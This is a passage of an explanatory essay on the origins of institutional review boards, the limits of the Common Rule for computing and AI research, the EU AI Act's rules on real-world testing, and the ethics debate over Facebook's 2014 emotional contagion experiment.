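# Why research ethics review never took hold in computing, and what AI labs review today

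## What is research ethics review, and where did it come from?

Research ethics review is the examination of a study's ethics by someone other than its authors, before the study starts or before its results are published. It is most established in medicine and psychology, where a committee reads the plan for an experiment on people and decides whether to approve it. In the United States that committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. A drug trial or a university psychology experiment normally cannot begin without the committee's approval, but most computing research, and nearly all research inside companies, has never needed it.

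### How the boards came about

Research ethics boards existed before a scandal led to the law requiring them. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009), the historian Zachary Schrag traces them to the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. From its opening in 1953, the hospital required a medical review committee to approve risky studies. Researchers elsewhere had no such rule. One fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled, with their parents' consent. Another, using NIH money, injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for their consent, reasoning that the procedure was safe and the word "cancer" would only upset them.

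In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service would give researchers grants only if colleagues at their own institution had reviewed the project beforehand. This was the first federal requirement for review boards outside the government. That December the Service clarified that the rule also covered the behavioral and social sciences, over the objections of sociologists who doubted that a local committee could judge their work.

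Meanwhile, the Public Health Service was running a study that no such committee should have approved. The main facts are in *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 1932 the Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began a study of 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. The researchers told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", did not obtain their informed consent, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance for taking part. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. An Associated Press story exposed the study in 1972. An advisory panel judged it "ethically unjustified", and the government ended it that November.

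Congress held hearings in 1973. By Schrag's account, officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the parent of the Public Health Service, feared that Congress would hand the whole subject to a new independent agency, so they rushed out formal regulations on 30 May 1974. The *National Research Act* (1974) became law six weeks later, on 12 July. Any organization that applied for federal health money for biomedical or behavioral research on people now had to show that it had a board, "to be known as an 'Institutional Review Board'", to protect those people's rights. The requirement has remained largely tied to federal funding ever since.

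Congress also set up a temporary commission of eleven members, exactly five of whom had to be people who had done research on human subjects. Its main job was to work out the ethical principles behind such research. Congress knew from the start that the department did not regulate all biomedical and behavioral research, so it also required the commission to study whether people in the unregulated research needed protection.

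The commission published its principles on 18 April 1979 as the Belmont Report, named after the conference center where it had met; the full text is in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, the later name of the same department). There are three principles, and the commission tied each to a practical requirement:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it requires informed consent.
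- Beneficence, which the commission treated as an obligation and not as kindness, means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. It requires a systematic weighing of risks against benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. It requires fair selection of subjects. Tuskegee was one of the commission's examples: the researchers used poor, rural Black men to study a disease that was by no means confined to them.

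The commission also had to define research. It contrasted research, which aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge", with practice, which aims solely to help a particular patient or client. A doctor who tries something unusual on one patient is practicing, while one who compares two treatments to learn which is better is doing research. The commission held that any activity with an element of research should go to review. This distinction works well in a hospital but less well for a company that alters its product to see how customers respond, since the company is neither treating anybody nor, in its own view, doing science. In a footnote, the commission declined to make any policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor body.

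HHS turned the commission's work into new regulations in 1981. Ten years later HHS and 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted identical wording, which is why it is called the Common Rule. They published the rule on 18 June 1991, and it took effect on 19 August, according to the notice reprinted in FDA's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991). The agencies revised the rule in January 2017. The revision took effect in July 2018, and new studies have had to follow it since January 2019.

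### How a board reviews a study

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the current procedure. A board must have at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in reviewing it.

The researcher first writes a protocol, which states the study's purpose and what will happen to the people in it, and submits it with a draft consent form. Someone then decides what kind of review, if any, the study needs, with four possible outcomes.

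A project counts as human subjects research only if it is a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The researcher must also either obtain information about living people by intervening in their lives or interacting with them, or use private information from which they can be identified. A study that only uses information about dead people does not count.

A study may be exempt if it belongs to one of several low-risk categories. One example in the regulation is an experiment in which consenting adults solve puzzles under different noise conditions. As Schrag recounts, federal officials advised in 1995 that investigators should not have the authority to declare their own work exempt, so researchers often have to ask the board whether a study qualifies.

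A study may qualify for expedited review if it involves no more than minimal risk (roughly, the risk of ordinary daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination) and is of a kind on a list that the health department publishes. The chair or one experienced member of the board can then approve it without a meeting, but only the full board can reject it.

The full board reviews everything else at a meeting where a majority of members, including a non-scientist, are present. Approval requires a majority of those present.

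Reviewers apply the same criteria to every non-exempt study, whichever route it takes, and these criteria clearly reflect the Belmont principles. The design must keep risks to subjects as low as sound research allows, and the remaining risks must be reasonable relative to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought. Researchers must select subjects fairly and add safeguards for people who are easy to pressure, such as children and prisoners. Where appropriate, they must also monitor the data for signs of harm, protect privacy and keep records confidential.

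The reviewers must also check the plan for informed consent. Before involving anyone in the study, the researcher has to explain its purpose, procedures, length, foreseeable risks and likely benefits in language the person understands, and make clear that the person can refuse or leave at any time without penalty. The board, rather than the researcher, decides whether consent can be waived. It can grant a waiver only if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researcher must also inform the subjects afterwards.

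The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has not. Federally supported research that needs a board's approval may not begin until the institution has certified that approval. The board reviews riskier projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or end a study that breaks its terms or causes unexpected serious harm. The main international statement on medical research, WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964, now includes a similar power. According to the association's slides, WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), committees have authority to "withdraw approval and suspend ongoing research".

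Two features of this system matter most for comparing it with what computing later tried instead. First, the board reviews a plan, so the researcher can respond to an objection by revising the study before it affects any participants. A reviewer who first sees the study as a finished paper can object just as strongly, but too late to protect the participants. Second, the board can refuse approval. A researcher who disagrees can argue with the board but cannot run the study without its approval. An ethics statement that authors write about their own work has neither feature, and a company committee that only gives advice lacks the power to refuse.

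The boards may still do their job badly. One risk is that they refuse research they should allow. Schrag writes that in 1975 the board at MIT told a researcher he could not interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing, because the interviews might be used against them. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, was so angry that he became the best-known critic of the whole system. As early as 1966, the sociologist Gresham Sykes had warned of the opposite failure, a committee that becomes "a mere rubber stamp" and only appears to solve the problem.

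There is little evidence on which of these failures is more common. A 1976 survey for the national commission covered 2,039 projects and found only three in which a breach of confidentiality had harmed or embarrassed a subject. Charles McCarthy, the official then in charge of the rules, later credited the policy for the scarcity of known abuses in social research. Schrag replies that this confuses correlation with causation. That seems right, because the rate of harm would be low if the boards worked, but also if the research had been harmless to begin with.

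The government has since done little to find out how well review works. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS oversees about 2,300 US boards and inspects few of them. One HHS agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year. Penn Medicine's *The Problem* quotes the report's conclusion that the two responsible federal offices had not assessed how effective the boards are. An IRB is therefore a more useful standard for how much power a reviewer can have than for how much good review does.

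### Four different things called review

People who write about the ethics of computing research use the word "review" for at least four activities, and treating one as a substitute for another causes a lot of confusion.

An institutional review board (IRB) protects the people in a study by reviewing the risks to them and deciding, before the study starts, whether it can go ahead.

Review of wider consequences concerns members of the public who never took part in the research but might be hurt once others use a finding or a tool. IRBs do not do this, because under the Common Rule a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since a committee of five or ten people at one university is badly placed to forecast the social effects of a discovery, and a board that could refuse a study on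 such a forecast could refuse nearly anything. In the 1974 Act, Congress ordered the commission to look separately at what new medical and behavioral science, and the technology that came with it, would mean for individuals and for society, but this was a single inquiry and did not create a standing board to decide cases. In computing, the job has fallen mostly to authors and to the ethics reviewers whom some conferences recruit, and they usually take it up when the paper is written.

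In publication review, a company's managers or an internal committee decide whether, when and in what form staff may publish their research. The review takes place after the work is done and before outsiders see it. It mainly protects the company's trade secrets and reputation, but it can also protect the public if a paper contains details that would help someone do harm.

In release review, a company decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy, usually under a safety framework. This is a published document that sets out what the company will test for and how it will respond to the results. The company's own leadership normally makes the decision shortly before launch, and the review is meant to protect users and the wider public.

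One project can call for all four kinds of review. Suppose an AI lab pays volunteers to argue about politics with a chatbot and measures how often they change their minds. An IRB would ask whether the volunteers knew what they were signing up for and whether the researchers corrected any falsehoods the chatbot had told them. A reviewer of wider consequences would ask what a political campaign might do with the method. Publication review would determine whether the lab published the results, and release review whether it offered the chatbot to customers. The lab could review the release carefully without ever asking anyone whether the volunteers should have been in the experiment.

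## Which computing research must by law be reviewed?

United States law requires review of very little computing research. The Common Rule covers research that the federal government pays for or carries out, and a later test excludes most of the computing research that meets this condition. The wording current in June 2026 is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, and a researcher can check a project against it step by step.

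### The tests in order

The federal rule applies to research on people that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided that the department has adopted the rule. A company that studies people on a federal grant needs approval for that study, though not for its others. A university may choose to review all research by its staff, but it now does so under its own policy. Before the 2018 revision, it could bind itself to the federal rule for all its research in the written assurance it files with the government. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, noted in its summary of the changes that assurances now apply only to research the government conducts or supports, and that the rest has no federal oversight.

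The work must also count as "research", which the rule ties to generalizable knowledge without defining "generalizable". The definition includes testing and evaluation, so it could cover most computing work, depending on what the work is designed to do. A product test meant only to help one team choose between two buttons is probably not research, but it probably would be if it were designed to contribute to psychology. The revised rule also excludes some activities, including journalism, criminal investigation and authorized intelligence and defense operations.

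The research must also involve a human subject, which means that researchers either have contact with a living person or use identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that it was not being recorded or would not be made public. Much AI research has no human subjects under this definition. Researchers do not interact with the people whose public web pages go into a training set, and a new benchmark of mathematics problems involves no subjects.

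The Common Rule also does not cover research on nonidentifiable private information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The report describes a concern that AI makes it easier to identify the people in supposedly anonymous records. The rule partly addresses this by requiring agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

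The rule binds only institutions that are "engaged" in the research, another word it leaves undefined. Under 2008 guidance from the federal oversight office, an institution is generally engaged if its staff interact with the subjects for the research, obtain identifiable private information about them or seek their consent. It is also engaged if it receives the federal grant directly, even if others do all the work with the subjects. An organization that only provides existing records is not engaged.

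What remains may still be exempt. Two exemptions matter most for computing:

- Benign behavioral interventions are brief, harmless and painless activities with adults who agree beforehand, such as playing an online game. The researcher must record the answers without identifying anyone, or show that disclosure would do no damage, or get a limited review of the privacy arrangements. Deception rules out the exemption unless participants have agreed in advance to be misled. A study that secretly replaces a human helper with a chatbot would therefore need ordinary review.
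- Secondary research reuses information that somebody collected for another purpose. It is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identifiers, does not contact the people and does not try to re-identify them.

### Harms that the board must leave out

Even when a project meets every condition for review, section 46.111(a)(2) excludes its long-range effects, such as those on public policy, from the board's review. The same paragraph requires the board to weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge the research may produce.

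A board may count the value of a study's knowledge to society in the study's favor, but it may not count the harm that knowledge might do to society. For example, researchers might measure how much a chatbot helps volunteers with no training in biology plan laboratory work. The board can ask whether the volunteers consented and whether their records are safe, but it cannot refuse the study on the grounds that the published results might show a terrorist which chatbot to use.

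The rule does cover some harm to bystanders. Institutions must report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", so a study that directly injured a passer-by would have to be reported to the board. But most worries about AI concern the later use of a method or a model, such as surveillance, job loss, or weapons, which the clause excludes from review. Much of the research behind these worries has no human subjects, so no board would see it even without the clause.

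### Five projects

A company A/B tests its chatbot by giving half its users a chattier version and measuring how long they stay. Because it has changed the users' environment in order to study them, they might well be human subjects, but the rule doesn't apply because no federal money is involved. Even with federal money, the company could argue that it wanted a better product, not generalizable knowledge. Publishing the results as science would weaken that argument, but would not by itself bring the company under the rule. The question is harder when university researchers take part, as they did in Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion.

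A university team with a federal grant that downloads a million photographs from the open web to train a face recognition system does not interact with the people in them. Those people are therefore human subjects only if the pictures are private information, and pictures posted for anyone to see generally are not. Even if a review board considered some of them private, the exemption for publicly available information could apply. Faces are highly identifying, but whether a picture is private depends on whether the person expected others to see it, even if they never expected it to be used to build a recognition system.

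When a company gives a university professor a file of chatbot conversations, the users count as human subjects only if the professor can readily identify them, for example because the file includes names. Even then, the project may be exempt if the professor keeps no identifiers in the research records. In either case, the university's duty begins with what its own staff do, so the company's earlier collection of the data goes unreviewed. If the professor had helped design an experiment on the users, the university would have a much weaker case for calling the work an analysis of existing records.

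Universities can read the definition of "human subject" more strictly than this, and in August 2025 the University of Washington did so for AI. Its revised interpretation captures some research where AI might re-identify people, so some studies of de-identified data that previously needed no review now do. The accompanying guidance covers only research led by its School of Medicine that enrolls the university's patients or uses its medical data, so it would not normally apply to a computer science professor with the file of chatbot conversations. Researchers covered by the guidance fill in an extra form on AI risks, and the board reviews one stage of development at a time. Early work that cannot affect patients' care usually gets expedited review, while a trial of a deployed system is more likely to go to the full board.

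If the NIH pays a university to test whether a therapy chatbot relieves depression, and researchers randomly assign patients to the chatbot or to ordinary care, a review board must approve the trial before it begins. The trial is federally funded and aims to produce general knowledge, and the researchers intervene in patients' lives. Weeks of therapy also don't qualify for the exemption for brief, benign interventions.

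If the chatbot counts as a medical device, separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules may also apply. These rules depend on the product being tested, regardless of who pays for the test, so they also cover a company's privately funded trial. This is the main exception to companies' general freedom from required review. In September 2022, the FDA proposed bringing its rules closer to the Common Rule, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it had not finalized the change as of April 2026.

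**Paid crowdworkers labeling text.** The fifth project is the hardest to classify. Machine learning researchers often hire crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small payments on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers interact with the workers and use what they produce, so the workers seem to meet the definition of human subjects. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) found that review boards disagree. Under Whittier College's policy, interviews about things or products may not count as research on people, while Loyola University's policy covers any study for publication in which researchers interact with participants.

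Few researchers appear to ask their board. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdwork at the main language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020, of which 14 mentioned a board's approval or an exemption. The other 689 did not necessarily break the rules, since their authors may have left the approval out or had no federal money. And if Kaushik and colleagues are right, many of the workers did not count as human subjects.

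### Are crowdworkers subjects or staff?

Their argument depends on the word "about" in the definition of a human subject, someone "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Information can come from a worker without being about the worker. In one study they discuss, researchers paid some workers 15 cents for each question they wrote, paid others an extra 15 cents whenever a question fooled a model, and compared how the two groups worked. Those workers were plainly subjects, because the study was about their behavior. A worker who marks the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence, and so by their argument is not a subject.

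They support this with an argument from symmetry. Researchers sometimes do the labeling themselves, and the classification of a task should not depend on who performs it, so the researcher and the crowdworker are either both subjects or both members of the research team. Nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves, so the crowdworkers are staff too. They add that if producing information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant in biology would absurdly count as one.

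This seems to be the right reading of the regulation, but it deals less well with what might happen to the workers. Kaushik and colleagues mention a study in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and they accept that such work is less benign than marking verbs. They want labor law to protect workers who are not subjects. But platforms in the United States generally treat crowdworkers as independent contractors, to whom minimum wage law and most workplace safety law do not apply. A crowdworker reclassified as staff may therefore lose the board's protection and gain very little from labor law.

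They also identify a loophole. One team can pay workers to write text and publish it with anonymous worker numbers, without studying the workers. A second team can then download the dataset and study them. One group has already used published datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a given document. The first project may need no review because it analyzes nothing about the workers, and the second may need none because it contacts nobody and uses no identifiable data. If one team had done both in a single study, it would have needed board review.

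They propose adding "releases" to the verbs in the definition, so that it would cover collecting data about people in order to publish it. They also want boards to judge a series of related studies together, because the new verb would not cover a team that keeps its data private and splits the work into two protocols. That would be difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of the question after collecting the data. The definition in force in June 2026 still reads "uses, studies, or analyzes".

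### Attempts to cover private research

HHS considered extending the federal regulations in the advance notice that began their last revision (HHS 2011). *An Overhaul for Human Research?* (Ghose) reports that the idea was to cover every study at an institution that receives government funding, even if a drug company paid for it. HHS's formal proposal, *NPRM 2015*, limited the extension to clinical trials, and the final rule of 2017 dropped it entirely.

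The deeper obstacle is that the rule works largely as a condition on federal money, which gives the agencies little authority over a company that takes none. Covering such companies would require an act of Congress. Senator John Glenn introduced a bill in 1997 to protect research subjects regardless of who paid for the research, and Representative Diana DeGette later introduced several others, but none became law.

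The 2015 proposal would have made little difference to computing even if it had been adopted, because the rule defines a clinical trial as a study of effects on "biomedical or behavioral health-related outcomes", and few A/B tests measure those. The broader change considered in 2011 would not have covered technology companies without federal grants.

Maryland went further than Congress. In 2002, the year after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, the state passed a law that requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds it. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation. As written, the law covers a company that experiments on its users in Maryland.

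It removes only the funding test, however, and keeps the federal definitions, so a company can still argue that its A/B test was product development and not research, or that an exemption applies. The argument is weakest for companies that publish their experiments as science, which gives them an incentive not to publish.

Elsewhere in the country, users fall back on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. A company that promised never to experiment on its users and then did so might be guilty of deception. Unfairness is harder to show, because the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Many A/B tests do harm that is too small or too spread out to qualify. The larger difference from a review board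 is that a regulator usually steps in after the experiment, and nobody has to approve the plan beforehand.

### Europe's rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring prior review of a company's experiment, but only for some systems. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this exemption.

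Article 60 governs such testing outside a regulator's supervised test program for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The company must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and wait for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. Testing can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must add protections for people vulnerable because of age or disability.

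Article 61 requires people's consent before they take part in a test. The company must first tell them the test's purpose and length, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse or withdraw without detriment, and how to ask the company to reverse or disregard a decision. It must document their consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement tests don't need consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but they must then not harm the people involved.

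Most of this would be familiar to a review board member, but the reviewer is a product regulator, so Article 60 leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require. The bigger limit is that Article 60 covers only "high-risk" systems. An ordinary chatbot generally isn't one, so the company in the A/B test above could run that test in Paris without submitting a plan under Article 60.

These rules are new. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the original Article 60 covered systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, but not those built into regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus widened the testing provisions, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendment also postponed the main duties for finished high-risk systems. According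 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The right to consent to a test therefore takes effect before most of the safety requirements for the product itself.

### The American oversight office

The Common Rule also depends on enforcement, which for HHS-funded research is the job of the Office for Human Research Protections. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported that cuts in spring 2025 left the office with about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. Its director, Molly Klote, lost the job that July after six months (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*). The government also disbanded the office's committee of outside advisers, which, according to the law firm Holland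 & Knight (2025), had recently produced guidance on AI in research on people. The HHS website still listed the committee in June 2026.

The office is still open. It issued newsletters in spring 2026, and its compliance division takes complaints. But it decides which complaints to pursue, and HHS says the process begins by asking the accused institution to investigate itself.

HHS wants to loosen the rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* proposes wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" and more flexibility over trivial changes to approved studies. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, found that the department also intends to clarify what counts as undue influence on vulnerable people. Gill's title overstates the evidence, since the department had not published any wording by 20 September. Wider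 exemptions would probably affect computing, because so many of its studies of people are short, online and low-risk.

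## How was Facebook's emotional contagion study published without ethics review?

In June 2014 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading American journal, published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users who did not know they were taking part. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who are not in direct contact. Adam Kramer worked for Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell, and Jamie Guillory was a doctoral student at Cornell when the experiment ran. Hancock and Guillory would have had to submit their plan to Cornell's review board if they had run the experiment on their own, but Facebook could have run it alone without outside review. Their joint project went ahead with no outside review of the experiment itself.

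### What Facebook did to the feeds

The study ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on the News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts. Friends post more than anyone can read, so Facebook's software already chose which posts to show. Kramer and colleagues describe two parallel experiments on people who used Facebook in English. In one, Facebook withheld some of the friends' positive posts, and in the other, some of their negative posts. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained one from the negative list. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Users could still see the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and the experiments did not affect private messages.

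Each experiment had a control group, whose feeds lost a matching share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so a user who missed 10% of the positive posts, the bottom of the range, missed about 4.7% of the feed on any given visit. A user at the top of the range missed 90% of the positive posts, or about 42% of the feed. Kramer later described the method as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content", in a statement that the law professor James Grimmelmann reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). That description is fair for users at the bottom of the range but not for those at the top.

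The researchers measured the wording of users' own posts that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something, and software counted the positive and negative words in more than 3 million posts. When Facebook withheld positive posts, people used about 10 fewer positive words and 4 more negative words per 10,000. When it withheld negative posts, they used 7 fewer negative words and 6 more positive words per 10,000.

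These effects are very small. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups by the spread among individuals, and psychologists often call 0.2 small. The two largest effects here were 0.02. Kramer and colleagues give the smallest as 0.001, but that is probably a misprint for 0.01, because the other three effect sizes match their test statistics and this one is ten times too low. They argued that tiny effects still matter at Facebook's scale, and estimated the total at hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

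The experiment also changed how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Facebook depends on its users' posts, so it would have reason to care about this result even if it had no interest in emotion.

### What the word counts can show

Facebook assigned users at random, so the change in their wording almost certainly came from the change in their feeds. It is much less clear whether their feelings changed, because nobody asked them. Kramer and colleagues point out that scores from this word list correlate with self-reported well-being and physiological measures. But counting words from a list cannot distinguish "happy" from "not happy", or a sincere post from a sarcastic one.

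People adjust what they say to the company they are in, so someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Kramer and colleagues rejected mimicry as a full explanation because people who were shown fewer negative posts also used more positive words in their own, which simple copying would not cause. Matching the general tone would cause it, though, so the study shows that emotional expression is contagious and only suggests that emotion is.

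This weakens some of the criticism too, because the fear that the experiment made depressed users worse relies on the same inference from people's words to their moods. Dingwall (2014), in *On the Ethics of Facebook*, thought it implausible that a few gloomy posts would be the last straw for anyone, given such a small effect. But a small average effect can hide a larger one on a few people, and the users' posts can't show whether it did.

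### Who looked at the experiment, and when

The experiment first went through Facebook's internal process, which approved it, according to *Why Can't We Be Friends?* (Schroeder, 2016). Outsiders learned almost nothing about that process. Kramer said only that Facebook's review practices had "come a long way" since early 2012.

Cornell's review board then concluded that Hancock "was not directly engaged in human research". It reasoned that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, so no review was required. The federal list of activities that generally make a university "engaged" does not include designing an experiment for someone else to carry out.

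The paper's list of contributions, as Grimmelmann noticed, credits all three authors with designing the research and Kramer alone with performing it and analyzing the data. Cornell's statement limits Hancock and Guillory's role to "initial discussions", analysis of the results and help with the paper. The accounts conflict, and if Hancock and Guillory helped design the experiment, it is hard to call it independent research by Facebook.

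Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, understood that Cornell's board had treated the users' data as a "pre-existing dataset". Retraction Watch reported that she presumed the data already existed when the researchers applied to the board. If so, the board first heard of the experiment after it was over, too late to suggest changes.

PNAS had the last chance to catch the missing review before publication. Its policy required approval by the authors' review board, a statement in the paper that all participants had given informed consent, and compliance with the Declaration of Helsinki. Fiske wrote that the authors had reported Cornell's approval. Fiske had chaired a review board for a decade and judged that the journal should not second-guess another one. But Verma wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the authors had told the journal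 the project "did not fall under" Cornell's program for protecting research subjects. This would mean that Cornell's board had not approved it.

Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief, published the expression of concern in the issue of 22 July 2014. Such a notice warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma wrote that adherence to the Common Rule was PNAS policy, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule when it collected the data. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

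This is a weak defense of the journal. A publication policy is useful because it can require more of authors than the law does, so one that lapses wherever the law doesn't apply adds nothing. Only Facebook employees had judged the manipulation itself.

### Consent and its defenders

Kramer and colleagues wrote that their work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which every user agrees, and that this constituted informed consent. Their argument was mainly about privacy, since software analyzed the posts and no researcher read them. Grimmelmann objected to the study's effect on users, telling the journalist Katy Waldman that exposing people to something that changes their psychological state is experimentation and needs informed consent.

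The policy was a poor basis for consent. Schroeder recounts that Facebook added the word "research" to it four months after the experiment. Even if the word had been there earlier, the policy would not have met the federal standard, which requires consent to a particular study, not blanket permission for any study a company later devises. Facebook also applied no age filter, so some of the users may have been children, for whom the federal rules add protections. AcaWiki's summary of Grimmelmann's 2015 article adds that users had no chance to opt out and that nobody told them about the experiment afterwards.

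Some critics called the arrangement "IRB laundering", meaning that academics avoid review by leaving the regulated part of a study to a company. The phrase implies a motive that nobody has proved. Kramer said Facebook wanted to test whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, which was a common worry, and was also concerned that gloomy posts might drive users away.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014) that the study's authors did nothing wrong if the idea came from inside Facebook and publication was an afterthought. If the idea came from outside and they set out to avoid a review board, Yarkoni argued, they behaved unethically while keeping to the letter of the law.

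Yarkoni was more confident about the experiment itself. Yarkoni argued that it added no risk beyond that of using Facebook, that companies ran thousands of similar tests every day, and that Facebook was one of the few that ever published any. Punishing Facebook would therefore teach other companies not to publish. Yarkoni also withdrew two earlier claims. One was that most users already knew that companies experimented on them, which users' surprise over the following days had disproved. The other was that a review board had approved the study.

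Yarkoni's best point is that many ethics boards would probably have waived consent, as they often do for low-risk studies. But a board could still have set conditions, such as excluding users under 18, which would have been easy with a sample this large. Yarkoni accepted that a board would almost certainly have asked for some kind of debriefing. Dingwall suggested that the published article could serve as a mass debriefing, but users who read it could not tell whether they had been in the experiment.

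A board might also have asked whether Facebook needed to alter anyone's feed. Three months before the experiment was published, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), including Kramer, had used rainfall to study emotional contagion in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also that of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, later studied the question on Twitter by observation alone, and gave the ethical problem with manipulating content as a reason. Methods like these depend on more assumptions than a randomized experiment does, so there was still a scientific case for the experiment, but nobody outside Facebook ever had to weigh it.

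### The A/B illusion

The most influential defense came from Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist. Few people mind when a company changes its product for everyone without evidence that the change is safe. But if the company compares the old and new versions by giving each to half its users, people call it experimentation and demand consent. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) named this reaction the "A/B illusion" and considered it a moral mistake. She argued that responsible innovators should test constantly, because the alternative is to impose untested changes on everybody.

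Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested for this objection in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 online participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections. Some read that the director would print safety precautions on all doctors' badges, some that he or she would put up posters, and some that patients would be randomly assigned to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The pattern appeared in eight of the nine fields they tried, but not for basic income policy.

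In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues classified participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

The main objection to this work is statistical. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn had found in six studies (*Critical Condition*, 2019) that people accept an experiment when they accept the policies in it. In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), a reply to Meyer's group, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn used an example to explain the conflicting results. Suppose 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is unacceptable to 30% of guests, and so is a peanut dessert, but serving one or the other at random is unacceptable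 to 60%, even though none of them objects to randomization.

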